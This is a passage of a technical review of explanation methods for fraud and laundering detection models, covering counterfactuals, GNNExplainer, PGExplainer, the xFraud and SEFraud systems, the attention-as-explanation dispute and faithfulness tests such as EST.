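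A counterfactual explanation answers this question by naming a small change to the payment that would have led to a different decision, such as "the bank would have approved this payment from a connection in the card's own country". Marques-Silva and Huang define a closely related idea, the contrastive explanation, as a smallest set of features that can change the decision if only their values change. The payment in the example has three, because removing the high amount, the new device or the country mismatch would each change the decision. None of the three is the single reason for the decision, so a bank that reports only one is choosing which one the customer sees.

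A bank can easily check a counterfactual by scoring the altered payment and seeing whether the decision changes, but finding one takes more work. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, for a model with ten features and a score that changes only gradually, about 20,000 evaluations would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the score by more than 1%.

The change also has to be possible. A card can't have fewer payments in the last day than in the last hour, and a customer can't make a device older. Both a customer and a thief with a stolen card can split a purchase into smaller amounts.

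## Graph explanations: masks computed afterwards and masks learned in training

A fraud ring is a group of accounts controlled by one person or gang, and the evidence for it often lies in what the accounts share. Suppose a new account, A, orders $60 headphones. The order looks ordinary, but it came from a tablet, D, that was also used by accounts B and C, both of which had chargebacks last month. Account A also shares a delivery address, H, with accounts F and G, whose owners have been good customers for ten years. Drawn as a graph, this example has seven points and six lines, with A, B and C each joined to D, and A, F and G each joined to H.

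If the data has a column counting the accounts on each device, SHAP could show that a count of three raised the score, but three accounts on one tablet may just belong to a family. The order is suspicious because two particular accounts on the tablet had chargebacks. To investigate, the analyst needs to know which two, so the explanation has to consist of links between the order, the tablet and those accounts.

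### How a score depends on links

A graph neural network represents each account, device and address by a list of numbers, called its embedding, and updates the embeddings in rounds. This is message passing, and one round has the form

$$h_v^{(l)} = \text{UPDATE}\Bigl(h_v^{(l-1)},\ \text{AGG}\bigl\{\text{MSG}\bigl(h_u^{(l-1)}, h_v^{(l-1)}, r_{uv}\bigr) : u \in N(v)\bigr\}\Bigr).$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the embedding of node $v$ after round $l$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $r_{uv}$ is the type of link between $u$ and $v$. Each neighbour sends a message, AGG combines the messages (for instance, by summing them), and UPDATE merges the result with the node's old embedding. In the first round, the tablet's embedding takes in the chargebacks of B and C. In the second, A's embedding takes in the tablet's, so A's score depends on two accounts that A has never dealt with.

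Suppose the network gives A these fraud scores when only some of the links are in place:

| Links in place | Fraud score of A |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.90 |
| A–D, B–D and C–D | 0.93 |
| A–D and either B–D or C–D | 0.84 |
| A–D only | 0.15 |
| None | 0.10 |

The shared address lowers the score a little because F and G are good customers. Either B or C alone is enough to make A look bad, so removing one of them changes the score much less than removing both.

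### GNNExplainer: a search for the links that matter

One natural explanation is a small set of links that keeps the score high. Six links make only 64 possible sets, so a computer could try them all. The eBay payments described below have about 82 links around them on average, which make more than $10^{24}$ sets. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, replaced this search with a gradual adjustment:

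1. GNNExplainer takes the part of the graph that can influence A's score, here all six links, and leaves the trained network unchanged.
2. It gives each link a random starting weight between 0 and 1. These weights form a soft mask, so called because a link can be partly in place. A hard mask would keep each link or drop it.
3. It multiplies each link by its weight and has the network score A again.
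4. It nudges the weights in the direction that makes the network's original verdict more probable, and repeats steps 3 and 4.
5. It drops the links with low weights and presents the rest as the explanation.

The quantity that these steps minimise is

$$-\log P\bigl(\hat y \mid A_c \odot \sigma(M),\, X\bigr) + \beta_1 \sum \sigma(M) + \beta_2\, \text{entropy}\bigl(\sigma(M)\bigr),$$

where $\hat y$ is the network's verdict, $A_c$ lists the links, $X$ holds the features, and $\sigma(M)$ is the mask. The first term is small when the masked graph still gives the original verdict. The second penalises large explanations, and the third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

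The size penalty determines how much of the ring the analyst sees. Keeping all three device links gives a loss of $-\ln 0.93 = 0.07$ plus three penalties, and keeping only two gives $-\ln 0.84 = 0.17$ plus two penalties. With a penalty of 0.2 per link, the total loss is 0.67 for three links and 0.57 for two, so the explanation includes B or C but not both, and which one may depend on the random starting weights. With a penalty of 0.005, it includes both.

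The address link disappears in either case because A scores higher without it. In a student dissertation, *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values*, Dao (2023) objects that these masks don't show whether a link raised or lowered the score, and adds Shapley values for links and features. This matters when most alerts in a review queue are false. An analyst who sees only the tablet won't learn that A shares an address with two trusted customers, which might be the best reason to approve the order.

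GNNExplainer also learns a mask over the features. Ying and colleagues replace a masked feature with values drawn from other nodes, much as SHAP draws on background data. Setting the feature to zero would be a poor way to remove it, because zero can be informative, as with an account that is zero days old.

Two steps of GNNExplainer lack a guarantee. In theory, it should average the network's output over many random subgraphs, but it uses one averaged graph instead. That substitution is safe only if the network's loss is convex, which Ying and colleagues admit is not true of neural networks. They rely on experiments in which the results looked good. The last step removes links with lower weights after the optimisation has finished, so the analyst doesn't see a link with a weight of 0.4, even though it helped to preserve the score. A bank can check for this by scoring the payment again with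 only the links in the explanation.

### PGExplainer: one explainer for many accounts

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every account. PGExplainer, by Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trains a second, small neural network (an MLP) that produces the masks for all accounts. To explain the score of account $v$, it gives the link between $i$ and $j$ the weight

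$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}\bigl([z_i; z_j; z_v]\bigr).$$

The $z$ terms are the final embeddings of the two ends of the link and of the account being explained. During training, $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so links switch on and off partly at random, and $\tau$ controls how close each link gets to fully on or fully off. If $\omega_{ij}$ is 2 and $\tau$ is close to zero, the link is on about 88% of the time. The small network learns which links have to be on for the fraud network to repeat its original predictions.

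After training, PGExplainer produces each new explanation in one pass over the links, and Luo and colleagues measured speeds up to 108 times those of GNNExplainer. However, it covers only links, so its explanations can't include a new device or an odd amount. It also applies the same learned parameters to every account. Luo and colleagues consider this an advantage because the explainer draws on patterns across the whole population, but it could make explanations worse for an account whose fraud is unlike anyone else's.

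### Planted shapes

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real fraud score, so researchers usually test these methods on artificial graphs. For BA-Shapes, Ying and colleagues generated a random network of 300 nodes, attached 80 five-node "houses" to it, and added some random links. A graph network then learns to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside one. The correct explanation for a node in a house is the house, and the explainer's score is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen link inside the house more weight than a randomly chosen link outside. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are trees with six-node rings and three-by-three grids attached, respectively. BA-2motifs, introduced by Luo and colleagues, has many separate graphs, half containing a house and half containing a five-node ring.

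The planted shape determines the right label, but a network can often get the label right from part of the shape. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a network trained to recognise several shapes. For two of them, the patterns that triggered the network most strongly didn't match the planted shape. To recognise one of these two, the network apparently needed only nodes with three neighbours of a different colour. An explainer that highlighted the complete shape would have received a perfect score, even though it misdescribed what the network used. Comparing an explanation with the planted shape therefore measures plausibility, the match with what really produced the label. It measures faithfulness only if the network uses the whole shape.

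### xFraud: explanations against expert judgment

eBay's xFraud was the first full fraud system to combine a graph network with an explainer of this kind and compare the explanations with expert judgment. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *xFraud*, built a graph of transactions, buyers, email addresses, shipping addresses and payment tokens such as cards. Each transaction has a link to everything it used. The largest version covers seven months and has 1.1 billion nodes and 3.7 billion links.

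The detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.907, compared with 0.896 and 0.888 for two other graph networks. These figures are from data in which filtering and sampling had raised the fraud rate from 0.016% to 4.33%. Rao and colleagues report that, without the sampling of genuine payments, one in three flagged payments would be fraudulent at a recall of 10%.

To test the explanations, Rao and colleagues picked 41 transactions, 18 of them fraudulent, along with everything connected to each. Five experts rated how important each node was to the prediction, from 0 to 2. The experts' agreement averaged 0.532 and ranged from 0.314 to 0.773 between individual pairs, compared with −0.006 for random ratings. Rao and colleagues then gave each link the average rating of the two nodes it connects and counted how many of the experts' top links were also among GNNExplainer's top links.

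| Share of top links in common with experts | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.127 | 0.454 | 0.791 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.445 | 0.692 | 0.921 |
| Edge betweenness | 0.469 | 0.718 | 0.923 |

Rao and colleagues call this strong agreement. GNNExplainer clearly beat random weights on the top five links, but the top-25 result is not very informative because random weights matched 79% of those links. Edge betweenness, in the last row, counts how many shortest paths in the graph run along a link. It is calculated without using the fraud model, yet it agreed with the experts slightly more often than GNNExplainer did. A method can apparently match expert opinion just by picking links in central positions, so agreement with experts is not evidence that an explanation describes the model.

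The experts' coarse ratings may also have hidden differences between the methods. On average, about 21 links tied for the highest rating, and Rao and colleagues broke ties at random. If 20 links tie for first place and an explainer picks five of them, on average only 25% of its picks will match the experts' random five, even though it made no mistake. All thirteen centrality measures in the study scored between 0.44 and 0.47 on the top five, which might be close to the best possible score.

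xFraud's final explainer mixes the GNNExplainer weights with edge betweenness, in proportions that Rao and colleagues fitted to the experts' ratings on 21 of the cases. On the other 20, the mixture with the best top-five result scored 0.4555, against 0.4554 for betweenness alone. It gave betweenness three quarters of the weight. Fitting an explainer to expert opinion in this way can make it more plausible and less faithful at the same time.

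The case studies are more informative. In the 16 cases with a single buyer, the detector flagged ten transactions, six of which were legitimate. One of those six scored 0.972 because the parcel was going to an address with many earlier frauds, but investigators cleared the account. The explanation highlighted the link to that address, which showed a developer that the network had flagged the purchase mostly because of its neighbours in the graph. In the 25 cases with several buyers, which look more like fraud rings, the detector raised no false alerts but missed six of the twelve frauds.

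eBay has published the ratings and the evaluation results, so other researchers can repeat the comparison. The transactions themselves are proprietary, although eBay offers a small anonymised set under a data-sharing agreement.

### SEFraud: masks inside the detector

*SEFraud* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds the masks into the fraud model instead of leaving them to a separate explainer. Researchers at Huawei, Peking University and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) developed this self-explaining model, and ICBC uses it in production. They objected to post-hoc methods because GNNExplainer was too slow and because an explanation produced after the score can't improve the score.

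SEFraud first runs a heterogeneous graph transformer, a graph network with separate learned parameters for each type of node and link. Each of its two layers scores every neighbour $s$ of a node $t$ with the product $K(s)\,W_{\phi(e)}\,Q(t)$, where $K(s)$ and $Q(t)$ are transformed embeddings of the two nodes and $W_{\phi(e)}$ is a matrix for the type of link between them. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The layer then takes the weighted sum of the neighbours' messages, transforms it and adds the node's previous embedding. SEFraud doesn't present the attention weights as its explanation, because they differ from layer to layer.

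Two small networks then produce one mask for the features and one for the links:

$$m_v = \text{FNet}\bigl(H^0_v \,\|\, H^L_v \,\|\, \text{type}(v)\bigr), \qquad m_e = \text{ENet}\bigl(H^L_s \,\|\, H^L_t \,\|\, \text{type}(e)\bigr).$$

Here $H^0_v$ holds the original features of node $v$, $H^L_v$ is its embedding after the last layer, and $\|$ joins the lists end to end. SEFraud multiplies the original features and links by these masks, and a detection network scores the reweighted graph. The features and links with the largest weights are the explanation.

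Training uses two scores for each account, $p^+$ with the masks as they are and $p^-$ with negated masks. The triplet loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{tr} = \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ d(y_i, p_i^+) - d(y_i, p_i^-) + \alpha\bigr),$$

where $y_i$ is the true label, $d$ is the cross-entropy between label and score, and the margin $\alpha$ is 0.1. For a fraud with $p^+ = 0.90$ and $p^- = 0.30$, the distances are 0.11 and 1.20, so the loss is zero. If the negated masks gave 0.88, the distances would be 0.11 and 0.13, and the loss would be about 0.08. The model thus has to do clearly worse when its masks point the wrong way. The combined loss adds the ordinary classification loss:

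$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{tr}, \qquad \lambda = 0.3.$$

Li and colleagues compared SEFraud with other graph networks on three datasets and also tested SEFraud with its parts removed one at a time. The figures are areas under the ROC curve, in percent.

| | Yelp | Amazon | ICBC benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| xFraud | 79.88 | 92.49 | 95.68 |
| GeniePath, an earlier graph network | 55.91 | 72.65 | 99.27 |
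| SEFraud | 86.77 | 93.23 | 99.69 |
| SEFraud without the triplet loss | 83.51 | 92.47 | 96.68 |
| SEFraud without the feature mask | 86.21 | 93.16 | 96.97 |
| SEFraud without the link mask | 84.06 | 92.64 | 99.37 |

The gain on Yelp is large, and recall was also higher there, at 78.64% compared with 72.46% for xFraud. But the Yelp data concern spam reviews of hotels and restaurants, and the Amazon data concern unhelpful reviewers of musical instruments. Only the ICBC benchmark is financial, and a simulator generated it from statistics about the bank's customers and their debts. Li and colleagues didn't include boosted trees with graph features, which are highly competitive with graph networks on IBM's laundering data.

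In production, ICBC trained SEFraud on one month of real data and tested it on the next, using four months in all. The average area under the curve was 97% and recall was 98%. Li and colleagues give no precision or false positive rate, so these results don't show how many genuine customers the model flagged for each fraud it caught.

The gain in speed is much clearer. SEFraud took 0.4 milliseconds to score an account and explain the score, while GNNExplainer needed about 7 seconds for an explanation in an industrial system. A bank can't use a method that takes 7 seconds if it wants an explanation with every payment at checkout. The difference matters less for a queue of 1,000 alerts, because GNNExplainer could explain them all on one machine in about two hours, before the analysts started work.

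### The evidence for SEFraud's explanations

Li and colleagues tested the masks on graphs with planted shapes. The masks outperformed GNNExplainer on all four datasets and PGExplainer on three.

| Match with the planted shape | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SEFraud's masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 74.2 | 92.6 | 97.8 |
| BA-Shapes | 92.5 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| Tree-Cycles | 94.8 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
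| Tree-Grid | 87.5 | 90.7 | 95.8 |

For this test, SEFraud's masks were attached to a simple graph network (a GCN), which the earlier explainers had also used. This made the comparison fair, but the model in the test wasn't the one that ICBC uses. Replacing the heterogeneous transformer with a GCN cut SEFraud's result on the ICBC benchmark from 99.69% to 63.41%. Good masks on a GCN that recognises house-shaped patterns are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the masks on a transformer that detects bad debtors.

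The other evidence comes from ICBC's own experts. Li and colleagues randomly selected 100 accounts that the model had flagged as fraudulent. The experts confirmed the cases and found the explanations logical and in line with their experience. In one case, the explanation listed an equity link with a known fraudster, a low behavioural score, and a large overdue balance compared with the amount lent. These are sensible grounds for suspicion that an analyst could act on.

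However, the experts rated the explanations without any controls, such as explanations from another method, explanations with shuffled weights, or explanations of false alerts. A person who already believes that an account is fraudulent will probably find an overdue balance convincing whether or not the model used it. The eBay study had such controls, and a measure that ignored the model did as well as the explainer.

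The real data also have about a fifth as many links per node as the benchmark. ICBC's monthly graphs had about 86,000 nodes and 18,000 links. Since 18,000 links can touch at most 36,000 nodes, at least 50,000 nodes, or 58%, had no links. For those accounts, SEFraud works like an ordinary model on a table of features, and the link mask explains nothing. Even on the benchmark, removing the link mask lowered the model's score by only 0.32 points.

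ENet has a further problem with rings, because it computes a link's weight from the link's type and its two ends, not from the account under review. Each link therefore has the same weight in every explanation. The link between A and address H would have the same weight in an explanation of A, where it supports approval, as in an explanation of F, where it connects a trusted customer to a ring. Ying and colleagues made the same objection to attention weights in 2019, and PGExplainer avoids the problem by including $z_v$ in its formula.

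### Why a built-in mask can still mislead

Li and colleagues argue that the masks must be valid because the detector uses them and is accurate. The first reason gives their claim some support, because SEFraud uses its masks to compute the score, and in the final scoring step a link with a weight of exactly zero carries no message.

Most weights in a soft mask aren't zero, though. Suppose three links have weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and their messages have strengths of 1, 3 and 3. After weighting, they contribute 0.9, 1.2 and 1.2. The link with the highest weight appears at the top of the explanation but contributes the least. The other two, which an analyst might never see, supply 73% of the total.

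The masks also depend on embeddings that already include information from the whole neighbourhood. When FNet computes the weight of A's account age, A's embedding already reflects the chargebacks of B and C. FNet could give account age a high weight whenever the neighbours look suspicious, and the detection network could then treat a high value as a sign of fraud. The analyst would read that A is suspicious because its account is new, when the cause was the ring.

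The triplet loss doesn't rule this out. It rewards the model for failing when the masks are negative, but the same training also changes the detection network, which could learn to fail on any negative mask, regardless of which links the mask had marked. Detection is worse without the loss, but the loss doesn't guarantee that the largest weights belong to the evidence the model used.

In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove that such failures are possible even when a model is perfectly accurate. The models they study have two parts, an extractor $e$ that picks a subgraph and a classifier $g$ that sees only that subgraph, so the prediction is $g(e(G))$. In their example, every graph contains many red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, and the task is to say whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor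 counts the red and blue nodes, then picks the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier outputs "yes" for violet and "no" for green. The model classifies every graph correctly, but its explanations never include the red and blue nodes that determine the answer.

In a fraud graph, the same thing could happen if every account were linked to both the bank's website and its mobile app. The extractor could mark the app link for fraudulent accounts and the website link for genuine ones. Because every account has both links, neither link is evidence of fraud, and the marks serve only as a code between the two halves of the model. Another copy of the model could use the opposite code and be just as accurate. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer can't create such a code because they run only after the detector has been trained.

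The theorem covers five published designs, and the failure also occurred in ordinary training. On the red and blue task, one model reached 98.9% accuracy, but the researchers' own test rejected 87% of its explanations as unfaithful. On graphs made from images of handwritten digits, the same design was 86.8% accurate, but its explanations highlighted the background, and the test rejected 99.5% of them. A different design was 94.7% accurate on the digits and highlighted the digit itself, and the test rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. A developer could not have identified the model with useless explanations from accuracy alone.

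Azzolin and colleagues did not test SEFraud, and their proof assumes hard masks, so it doesn't apply to SEFraud directly. Their models were also trained to give very short explanations, which encourages codes of this kind. SEFraud's loss has no penalty for size, so its explanations are more likely to have the opposite fault of including a lot of irrelevant material around the real evidence. Azzolin and colleagues report that earlier research found this fault in models that weren't trained to keep explanations short.

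### Tests and repairs

The test behind those rejection rates is the Extension Sufficiency Test, or EST. It keeps everything in the explanation, deletes various parts of the rest of the graph, and checks whether the prediction changes:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\bigl(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\bigr).$$

$R$ is the explanation, $G$ is the full graph, and $G'$ is any graph in between. If the explanation of account A were only the link A–D, EST would at some point delete B–D, C–D and the address. The score would drop from 0.90 to 0.15, and the explanation would fail.

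Older measures make only one kind of change, such as deleting random links, and a bad explanation can still pass. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, that an explanation can score well on one such measure and badly on another. The 2026 team trained models to give explanations that the team knew were wrong. EST rejected between 48% and 100% of these explanations, while some older measures rejected almost none in some settings.

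EST may reject a good explanation because a graph with pieces missing is unlike the graphs the model was trained on. It also passes an explanation that includes many irrelevant links, as long as all the evidence is there, so an explanation that consists of the entire graph always passes. One model in the 2026 experiments had a rejection rate of zero because its explanations were the entire graph.

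Making explanations as short as possible would avoid the padding but bring back an earlier problem, because the shortest explanation may leave out causes of the prediction. A faithful explanation has to include every cause, and *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that on some tasks the smallest subgraph that determines the prediction has no faithfulness at all. For account A, the links A–D and B–D are enough to give a score of 0.84, at which the merchant described earlier would decline the order. An analyst who saw only those two links would investigate B but not C.

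*Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) describes a network that explains a whole class of graphs by how subgraphs depend on each other. The researchers check an explanation by removing the dependencies on the important subgraphs, which should change the predictions a lot, and then by keeping only those dependencies, which should change them little. The experiments used datasets of molecules. A fraud team could use a class-level explanation to learn what the model treats as a typical fraud ring, but an analyst deciding on one payment would still need a local explanation.

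The most useful next step for SEFraud would be to run a test like EST on the deployed model, since Li and colleagues did not report one. The test would take little computing time. Azzolin and colleagues used 50 altered graphs per explanation, which SEFraud could process in about 20 milliseconds.

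## Attention weights as explanations

Many graph networks and transformers compute attention weights, which look like an explanation. When such a model combines several inputs, it gives each one a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A bank could show its analysts the linked accounts or past payments with the largest weights. This would take almost no extra computation, because the model computes the weights anyway, whereas GNNExplainer, as Li and colleagues point out, needs retraining for every case it explains. But researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether a large weight means that the input is a reason for the score.

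### How attention enters the score

GATv2 is a common graph attention layer, which Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, use to detect laundering. To update the embedding of account $i$, the layer computes a raw score $s_{ij}$ for each neighbour $j$, turns the raw scores into weights, and adds up the neighbours' messages in those proportions:

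$$s_{ij} = a^\top \text{LeakyReLU}\bigl(W[h_i \,\|\, h_j \,\|\, x_{ij}]\bigr), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad h_i' = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W h_j\Bigr).$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are embeddings, $x_{ij}$ holds the features of the link, $a$ and $W$ are learned parameters, and LeakyReLU and $\sigma$ are simple nonlinear functions.

Suppose an account shares a device with three others. For simplicity, let each message be a single number that is positive if it raises the fraud score.

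| Neighbour | Raw score | Weight | Message | Weight × message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, a trusted customer | 2 | 0.665 | −0.2 | −0.133 |
| Q, with one chargeback | 1 | 0.245 | 1.0 | 0.245 |
| R, with ten chargebacks | 0 | 0.090 | 4.0 | 0.360 |
| Total | | 1.000 | | 0.472 |

P gets two thirds of the attention weight but lowers the total, while R gets the least weight and contributes the most. Removing R would lower the total to 0.12, and removing P would raise it to 1.81 because Q and R would then share all the weight.

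A sequence model can use attention in the same way on a customer's past payments. An encoder, such as an LSTM, turns payment $t$ into a list of numbers $h_t$. The model compares this list with a query $q$, which could represent the payment under review. In the form that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied,

$$\alpha_t = \text{softmax}_t\bigl(v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2\, q)\bigr), \qquad \hat y = \sigma\Bigl(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Bigr),$$

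where $v$, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $\theta$ are learned and $\hat y$ is the score. The sum inside the last bracket equals $\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$, so each payment contributes its weight times a value, $\theta \cdot h_t$. A list of attention weights leaves out the value.

### The argument for attention

The case for reading the weights as reasons has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The weights determine what the model combines.
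2. What the model combines determines the score.
3. So the inputs with the largest weights are the reasons for the score.

The first premise is true of embeddings within a single layer, but an analyst wants to know about accounts and payments. An LSTM's $h_5$ summarises the first five payments, so a large weight on it may be due to the second payment. In a graph network with two layers, information from an account two links away is multiplied by two weights. If the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.25, only 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 of the message gets through, but averaging the weights over the layers would give 0.575. Most models also have several attention heads, which compute separate weights. If one head gives a link 0.9 and three others give it 0.1, the average is 0.3, even if the score depends almost entirely on the first head.

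The second premise leaves out information that bypasses attention. Many networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, $h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + f(h^{(l)})$, so an account's own features can reach the score whatever the weights are. Shahbazi and colleagues' models also pass the amount, time, currency match and format of a transfer straight to the final classifier, so if the payment format revealed a launderer, the attention weights would not show it.

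The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. In the example with P, Q and R, both premises are true, yet the account with the largest weight is a reason against suspicion.

### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace tested attention on text, including film reviews, news and hospital notes. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

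To test the first point, they ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to each word. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Depending on the dataset, the average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47 for LSTMs, and between 0.48 and 0.84 for simpler encoders that process every word separately. One would expect this difference if the problem comes partly from summaries that mix several inputs.

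To test the second, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and changed its attention weights. In one negative film review, the model had given a large weight to "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the review's weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's first result convincing but rejected the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen the altered weights separately for each text and inserted them into a network trained with other weights, so the altered weights did not come from any working model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides one of several possible explanations, so finding another does not make it false.

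They then trained complete rival models to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention. For film reviews, one rival had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.906, against the original's 0.902. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale from 0 to 0.693. However, the rivals' attention was less extreme than the weights Jain and Wallace had constructed.

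In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that reads each word on its own. On film reviews, the network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the weights of a more extreme rival model. The original weights evidently contained information about which words are useful for the task, but this does not show which words the original model used.

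Their most practical test for a bank is to retrain the model with all attention weights fixed at equal values. On two news datasets, the F1 barely fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), but on diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If a fraud model performs as well with equal weights, there is little point in showing an analyst the learned ones.

### Better uses of the weights

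Later methods treat the weights as ingredients of an explanation. Attention rollout, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists among the standard methods for transformers, multiplies the weights through the layers:

$$\tilde A = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \tfrac12\bigl(A^{(l)} + I\bigr).$$

$A^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. Rollout gives the two equal weight, so it assumes that half of every embedding bypasses attention, regardless of what the trained model does. It also leaves out the value vectors. Relevance propagation instead passes the score backwards through the attention and the other layers, keeping the total constant at each step.

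*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes Grad-SAM, which sets negative gradients of the score with respect to the attention weights to zero, then multiplies each weight by its gradient. In the example above, the gradients are the messages, so P gets 0, Q gets 0.245 and R gets 0.360. This correctly ranks R first but, like GNNExplainer's masks, hides evidence in the customer's favour.

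*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that researchers should intervene on attention heads and observe how the output changes, because patterns in the attention weights cannot establish what drives a prediction.

In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) propose scoring a link in a graph network by multiplying the weights along each path from the link to the account under review, then adding the products. In their example, a link carries one message directly with weight 0.25. It carries another in the earlier layer with weight 0.9, which is then multiplied by a weight of 0.25, so the link's score is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475.

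Tests on seven public graphs, none about fraud, set one link's raw score to zero at a time and measured how far the model's confidence fell. On the original graph attention network, GAT, the path method's scores had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.88 with this fall, compared with 0.05 to 0.37 for a plain average of the weights. On GATv2, the path method's correlation was only 0.03 to 0.27, although the method was better at identifying links that changed the predicted class.

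The test itself may partly explain the weak GATv2 results. Raw scores in GATv2 can be well below zero, and setting such a score to zero raises the link's weight instead of lowering it. Still, a bank that uses GATv2 cannot rely on the good results for GAT.

### Attention and known laundering rings

In September 2026, Shahbazi and colleagues compared attention with GNNExplainer on a version of IBM's synthetic laundering data with 5,078,345 transfers among 518,573 accounts. Of these transfers, 5,177 (0.10%) are laundering. The researchers trained three GATv2 models with four attention heads each. The basic model has two layers, and the large one has three wider layers with residual connections. The improved model is as large, but it also passes messages against the direction of payment, updates the links' embeddings and numbers the transfers at each account. On later transfers, the basic model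 had a PR-AUC of 0.257, the large one 0.342 and the improved one 0.649. XGBoost, given the same features but no links, reached 0.385.

To test the explanations, the researchers selected laundering transfers whose rings the simulator had recorded, and treated the rest of each ring as the correct explanation. They ranked the surrounding transfers twice, once with GNNExplainer and once by attention weight averaged over the heads. They picked as many transfers from the top of each ranking as there were in the ring, then calculated the overlap by dividing the number of transfers in both the picks and the ring by the number in at least one of them. If a ring has ten transfers and five of the ten picks belong to it, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%.

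For the improved model, the average overlap was 21.4% for GNNExplainer, 10.5% for attention and 1.0% for random picks. The results varied widely by pattern:

| Pattern, improved model | GNNExplainer | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-in (many accounts pay one) | 34.8% | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| Fan-out (one account pays many) | 16.7% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Cycle (money returns to its start) | 18.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
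| Gather-scatter (many pay one, which pays many) | 8.1% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| Scatter-gather (one pays many, which pay one) | 19.7% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Random (no fixed shape) | 48.0% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Stack (several layers of accounts) | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Rings with no fixed shape account for more than half of attention's average score. Attention did worse than random picks on scatter-gather rings in all three models. It beat GNNExplainer on gather-scatter rings in all three, scoring 8.2% to GNNExplainer's 5.2% in the basic model. Both methods scored zero on stacks in the basic and large models, mainly because only about 24% of a typical stack was close enough to the transfer for the model to use. The study excluded an eighth pattern, bipartite, because no part of the ring was close enough.

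Over all 35 transfers, GNNExplainer's lead was statistically significant in every model. But each pattern had only five transfers, and with five pairs the researchers' test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so no result for a single pattern could reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Attention's win on gather-scatter and its loss on fan-in may both be due to chance.

The comparison also used plain averages of attention weights, which Shin and colleagues found much less informative than weights multiplied along paths. Nobody has yet reported the path method's results on these rings.

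### Finding the ring is not the same as using it

Shahbazi and colleagues call the overlap between an explanation and the ring "faithfulness". But it measures plausibility, as a match with a planted shape does, because the model may not have used the ring. Their XGBoost model had no access to the links, yet it detected laundering better than two of the three graph networks. A graph network could presumably also rely on amounts, payment formats and account totals rather than the ring. A faithful explanation would then omit the ring and have a low overlap.

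The fan-out results show how much the two measures can differ. Suppose account S pays D1, D2 and D3, and the model scores the transfer from S to D1 using the embeddings of S and D1. In the basic and large models, an account receives messages only from accounts that have paid it. The transfers to D2 and D3 therefore change the embeddings of those two accounts, but they can't affect the embedding of S or D1 unless the money flows back to one of them. Yet an explanation scores higher on overlap if it includes those transfers. GNNExplainer got 9.7% on fan-out rings in the basic model and 12.3% in the large one, probably in large part for links that had no influence on the model's score.

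The random baseline was also easy to beat. In a fan-in ring, every transfer goes to the same account, so a rule that lists the other payments into that account would find much of the ring without a model. The eBay study had included such baselines.

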